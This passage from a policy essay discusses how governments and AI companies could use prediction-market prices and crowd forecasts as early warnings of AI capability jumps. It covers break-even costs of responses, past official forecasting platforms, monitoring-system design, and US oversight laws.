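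Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% chance that a capability jump is coming. Four signals then rise, and each rise is three times as likely when a jump is coming as when one isn't. If the signals are independent, the odds go from 1:9 to 81:9, a probability of 90%. If three of them copy the first, the odds go to 3:9, a probability of 25%.

False prices also last longer when forecasters copy one another. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated a wealthy trader with a mistaken belief, who moved the price further and for longer when other traders followed the crowd and learned slowly. The protection that a matching Metaculus question seemed to give Manifold markets would presumably disappear if Metaculus users copied their forecasts from Manifold.

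The price that most people copy may not be the most accurate one. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) notes that the most visible prediction market was the least accurate in the 2024 US election. It argues that journalists, donors and officials can coordinate around a public number even if it contains little information.

Waiting a few hours removes some of the noise. Nechepurenko compares two moves in the contract on Donald Trump winning that election. After the June debate with Joe Biden, the price rose 11 points, but four hours later it was only two points above its starting level. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, it also rose 11 points, and it was still up 11 points four hours later. A four-hour delay matters little if the lead time is weeks. It would not have filtered out the false prices on Manifold, most of which were still there after a week.

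Analysts can also record when each signal moved and trace the information behind the move. If a Metaculus median shifts two hours after an article about a move in a Polymarket price, and forecasters' comments cite only that article, the two moves should count as one piece of evidence. A private test result from an evaluator who had not seen the price would count as a second piece.

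## How governments and AI companies could act on a forecast shift

A warning that is wrong most of the time can still be worth acting on if the action is cheap enough. Officials should act when the warning's precision, multiplied by the loss the action would avert if the warning is true, exceeds the cost of acting:

precision × loss averted > cost

The weekly signal in the earlier example had a precision of 29%, or 2.5 false warnings for every true one. Officials who acted on every warning would fund 3.5 responses for each useful one, so responding is worthwhile only if a useful response prevents losses of more than 3.5 times the cost of a single response.

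Acting on a warning usually prevents much less than the total damage. If a new model could help criminals do $1 billion of damage, and a week's notice would let software maintainers prevent 2% of it, the notice would save $20 million.

### Starting with a phone call

The table ranks five responses by cost, using invented figures. The last column is the cost divided by the loss averted, which gives the lowest precision at which the response pays for itself.

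| Response | Cost | Loss averted if the warning is true | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the laboratories what happened | $10,000 | $1 million | 1% |
| Run an urgent evaluation | $100,000 | $2 million | 5% |
| Convene experts | $300,000 | $3 million | 10% |
| Raise security | $4 million | $20 million | 20% |
| Delay a release | $200 million | $400 million | 50% |

At a precision of 29%, a single warning justifies every action except the delay. If jumps came only once in two years, the same signal would have a precision of 9% and would justify only the questions and the evaluation.

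People who disagree about delaying a release will mostly disagree about how much loss the delay would avert. Someone who thinks it would avert $1 billion needs only 20% of alarms to be real, and someone worried about extinction could justify a delay on very weak evidence. A quick test can make this disagreement matter less, though better forecasts won't settle it. Suppose an urgent evaluation detects 90% of real jumps and wrongly reports a jump after 10% of false alarms. A positive result raises the probability of a real jump from 29% to 78%, and a negative result lowers it to 4%. Officials who waited for the result would delay about one release a year instead of three or four.

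Governments and AI companies can wait before acting on a forecast shift only if it comes early enough. The leak about Claude Mythos Preview came 12 days before the official announcement, which was perhaps enough time for an evaluation if the company cooperated. A prediction-market price that moves an hour before the news leaves time for a phone call but not an evaluation.

Whether officials should act depends on how high the forecast is, not on how suddenly it moved. A shift changes what they should do only when it moves the forecast past the break-even point of some response, which is the probability at which acting and not acting have equal expected value.

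If the price jumps in a prediction market on an AI company's own unreleased model, employees may be leaking information or trading on it, and the company needs to find out. If the jump concerns a rival's model, the company could check its defences against whatever that model might be able to do. It could also rush out its own model, which would be a bad outcome if the alarm were false. A sensible policy would let the company tighten its safety measures in response to an unconfirmed signal, but never loosen them.

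### What officials have done with forecasts

Governments have collected crowd forecasts for more than a decade, but there is little sign that they act on them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, planned a prediction market on the Middle East. In 2003, one senator called it a "federal betting parlor" and Congress shut it down within days, according to The Preamble's *A Casino for Military Intelligence*.

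In 2010, US intelligence agencies tried again with a prediction market on their classified network, in which staff traded points instead of money. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, which were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 national security professionals to examine why so few analysts used the forecasts. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market. No office would take over the project permanently, and its funding expired in 2020. A parallel programme that polled forecasters was even more accurate, but none of the 25 interviewees knew of any attempt to use its forecasts in a finished report.

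Of the 25 people interviewed, 60% blamed the forecasts' limited influence on bureaucratic politics, 56% on a lack of interest among decision-makers and 48% on ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% thought the tools were too hard to use. Many of the interviewees had ties to forecasting projects, so they had little reason to understate the projects' influence.

An action that breaks even when an event has a 29% chance of happening is worth taking if the chance is 40%, but not if it is 20%. One argument is that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on such a difference. That may describe how officials decide now, but it would be false for anyone who had worked out break-even points.

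The British government launched its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), the platform's users included civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies, and in about a year 1,300 people from 41 government departments and elsewhere made more than 10,000 forecasts. In February 2023, INFER (2023), a US forecasting programme that RAND now runs, announced that the two platforms would compare forecasts on identical questions about science and technology, including AI.

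In August 2024, the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a supplier of crowd-forecasting software. Cosmic Bazaar has since ended, though its work may resume at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, according to HUMINT's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*. Many officials took part, but the counts are not evidence that any minister changed a decision.

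Sweden's platform, Glimt, seems closer to practical use. Members of the public forecast on questions from Ukrainian officials, and Ukraine uses some of the results in its analysis of open sources. This account comes from the head of Cultivate Labs, a forecasting software company, so he has an interest in presenting such projects as useful.

Official interest in public betting markets is more recent. A 2025 article in the US Army's *Military Intelligence Professional Bulletin* proposed using Polymarket odds as leading indicators. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions* similarly urges security agencies to treat the markets as real-time sensors. Neither proposal commits an agency to anything.

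The Pentagon has tried to stop its own people from moving the prices. *New Pentagon directive bans troops from using nonpublic info to bet* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth banned troops from betting on nonpublic information in October 2026, warning that "our enemies watch movements in these markets". An enemy cannot tell whether a price moved because of a leak, a guess or a deliberate deception, but a few hours' notice is enough to ready air defences, so even a doubtful signal may be worth a response. Fixing thousands of software flaws takes longer, so the same notice is less useful against a new AI model.

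A post titled *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* gives the Democrats' replacement of Joe Biden as their 2024 candidate as an example of a major decision based on market movements. The example is weak because party leaders had watched the same debate and read the same polls as the traders.

### Bodies that update between annual reports

The International AI Safety Report is an assessment by about 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI announced o3 after the experts had finished writing the first edition, so Bengio added a note about it before publication in January 2025. Later that year the group began publishing short "key updates" between full reports. The first, on 15 October, covered the gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 88 days after OpenAI announced its result. Such an update informs readers much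 sooner than the next annual report would, but it gives them no advance warning of a capability jump.

Sentinel works faster, with forecasters who scan the news for signs of global catastrophe and publish a weekly brief that assigns probabilities to what they find. A weekly schedule delays the average item by three or four days, which matters little for a threat that builds over months. Sentinel's founders also planned an emergency response team to act on the forecasters' findings. But Sentinel still relies mainly on public news, and it recently moved its date for superhuman AI earlier after companies had been describing faster progress for months.

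The international report has the backing of many governments but takes months to respond, whereas Sentinel takes days but has no authority to make a company answer questions. A government could combine speed with authority by giving a small team of forecasters a direct line to officials who can demand answers. The American intelligence market failed partly because it lacked such an arrangement. Several of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed thought analysts would have used the forecasts if a single senior official had asked to see them.

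### Designing a monitoring system

An agency should choose its thresholds before it sees the data and decide how it will respond if each one is crossed. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for revising plans that assume slow progress. One is AI completing several-week software projects on its own, which outside testers can check. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Only the companies can measure this, so an agency that adopts the second trigger must also get regular reports from them. Sarma and colleagues also suggest basing security measures on new capabilities and help for workers on actual job losses.

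Costly responses should require two signals with different sources. Suppose a second signal also precedes half of all jumps and gives a false alarm in 5% of quiet weeks, independently of the first. With two jumps a year, requiring both to move would give these results:

| Rule | True warnings a year | False alarms a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1 | 2.5 | 29% |
| Both, if independent | 0.5 | 0.125 | 80% |
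| Both, if one copies the other | 1 | 2.5 | 29% |

A delay is worth considering when a second, independent signal also moves, but requiring both signals would miss three in four jumps. The agency can therefore respond to one signal with questions and an evaluation, and reserve more disruptive steps for cases where both move.

Market data also need cleaning. In the conflict markets that Fan and colleagues studied, wash trades made up 13.8% of the shares traded. The researchers removed these trades, ignored trades below one dollar and left out contracts that had not traded in the previous three days before reading the remaining deadlines together as one forecast. They recommend that platforms display the near-term probability implied by the full set of deadlines, and publish recall alongside accuracy.

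Their method needs many deadlines. Polymarket listed 63 for a US strike on Iran in 2026. For AI, an agency could commission monthly deadlines on a few specific capabilities, such as whether any model can take control of a standard test network without human help. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* criticises existing AI contracts as too coarse and gives four tests for a good one:

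- Anyone can check the result. A question about whether AI "caused" something fails, because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI.
- Someone will keep publishing the underlying data in the same form.
- No trader can easily change the outcome.
- Enough people care to trade.

A contract on an unreleased model usually fails the second test because it depends on the company choosing to disclose the result. A government evaluator that promised to publish results on fixed dates would solve this, so giving evaluators better access to the companies would also make better markets possible.

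The fourth test is about money. The essay proposes that AI companies, other large firms or donors sponsor markets by paying traders who narrow the gap between buying and selling prices, but it says nobody knows how large the payments must be. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that official markets have a further handicap because intelligence agencies can't let their analysts bet real money, even though cash makes markets on subjects other than sport more accurate.

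One kind of subsidy has a known maximum cost. Under Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, the sponsor runs an automatic trader that always offers a price. If the outcome that occurs had a starting price of p, the sponsor loses at most

b × ln(1/p)

where b determines how much money it takes to move the price. With b set at $10,000 and a Yes price starting at 5%, the sponsor loses up to $30,000 if the event happens and about $500 if it doesn't. If 5% is the true chance, the average loss is at most $2,000, so 40 such questions would cost no more than about $80,000 on average.

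A trader who knew the event was coming could push the price from 5% to 50% for about $6,400 and profit by $23,000. The profit would pay for some research, but it could also tempt an employee to break a confidentiality agreement, so the sponsor should check traders' identities. Short deadlines keep the subsidy effective because traders don't have to tie up money for years.

Finally, the agency should log every alarm with its date, the signals that moved, the response and what the evaluators found. It needs the evaluators' findings because a successful response can make a true warning look false. It should also log jumps that no alarm preceded, since otherwise it can't calculate what share of jumps its alarms caught.

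Even a complete log takes years to become informative. At 3.5 alarms a year, the agency would have 14 after four years. If four of them were true, the estimated precision would be 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 58%. Under the hypothetical costs above, a precision of 8% would justify only the questions and the evaluation, while 58% would justify even a delay. The agency could learn faster by practising on more frequent events, such as model releases, though good results there would not prove that it could spot a capability jump.

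A log may also meet resistance. One person told Samotin and colleagues that middle managers in the intelligence agencies may have feared that numerical forecasts would leave a record of mistakes.

### Looking inside the companies

Officials can also get information directly from the companies. By June 2026, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported for Roll Call. On 3 December, the White House's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of an existing nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

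California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Mythos Preview went from internal use to public announcement in 42 days, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived too late. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

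Congress has been slower. A House measure would have required incident reports and outside audits, but none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger bills that had been proposed by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations for checks. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally.

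| Source of information | When officials could learn of a jump | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reviews | Before release | A company can decline |
| SB 53 | After an incident, or in a periodic summary | A jump need not cause an incident |
| MONITOR Act, if passed | Before release | Models that a company keeps internal |
| SAFE AI Act, if passed | Before internal use | Most measures start after 18 months |
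| Forecasts and market prices | Whenever news leaks | Most alarms are false |

Testing before internal use would give officials the most notice. With Mythos Preview, they would have had it at least 30 days before the leak. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, officials would need a measure like Anthropic's internal index, whose first estimate of the company's speed-up was uncertain by a factor of more than two.

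The bill's delay in taking effect is a serious weakness. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028, later than the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher to arrive. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but would have few evaluators inside the companies to advise when to use them. Outside signals would be most valuable during those 18 months.

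### Would outside signals still be needed?

Once evaluators are inside the companies, there is a good case for officials to ignore the forecasts. Evaluators can measure what a model does instead of guessing from hints, as traders must, and they can test a capability even if no market contract covers it. If a price then rises on rumours about the same model, officials learn nothing new, and every false alarm takes staff time away from testing.

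The main reply is that officials need a way to check what companies tell them. Under a voluntary scheme, companies decide what to show, and even a legal right of access depends on evaluators knowing which models exist. The post on transparency argues that markets can reveal insiders' private information, which would make it harder for a laboratory to conceal a dangerous model. It accepts that they could also leak information that should stay secret. Protecting employees who report concerns to a regulator would reveal more than a market price could, with less risk of leaks.

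A better argument for keeping outside signals is that governments can't inspect every AI developer. The White House accord applies to six American companies, so it provides no information from inside DeepSeek or other Chinese developers. Most other governments have no right to inspect the American laboratories.

To estimate roughly how much the signals could add, suppose evaluators have access to the companies responsible for 80% of jumps and detect 90% of the jumps there. They would miss 28% of all jumps, or 0.56 a year if there are two a year. An outside signal that precedes half of those would give 0.28 true warnings a year, alongside the usual 2.5 false alarms. So when the signal moves and the evaluators have found nothing, there would be about a one in ten chance that a jump is coming. The chance would be lower if a company that hides a model from inspectors also hides it well from traders.

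With the invented costs above, a one-in-ten chance justifies calling the company again and running another evaluation, but not raising security. Getting an answer is harder when the developer is in another country and has no duty to give one. In that case, officials could test whatever the developer has released and ask their intelligence agencies to look into the rumour.
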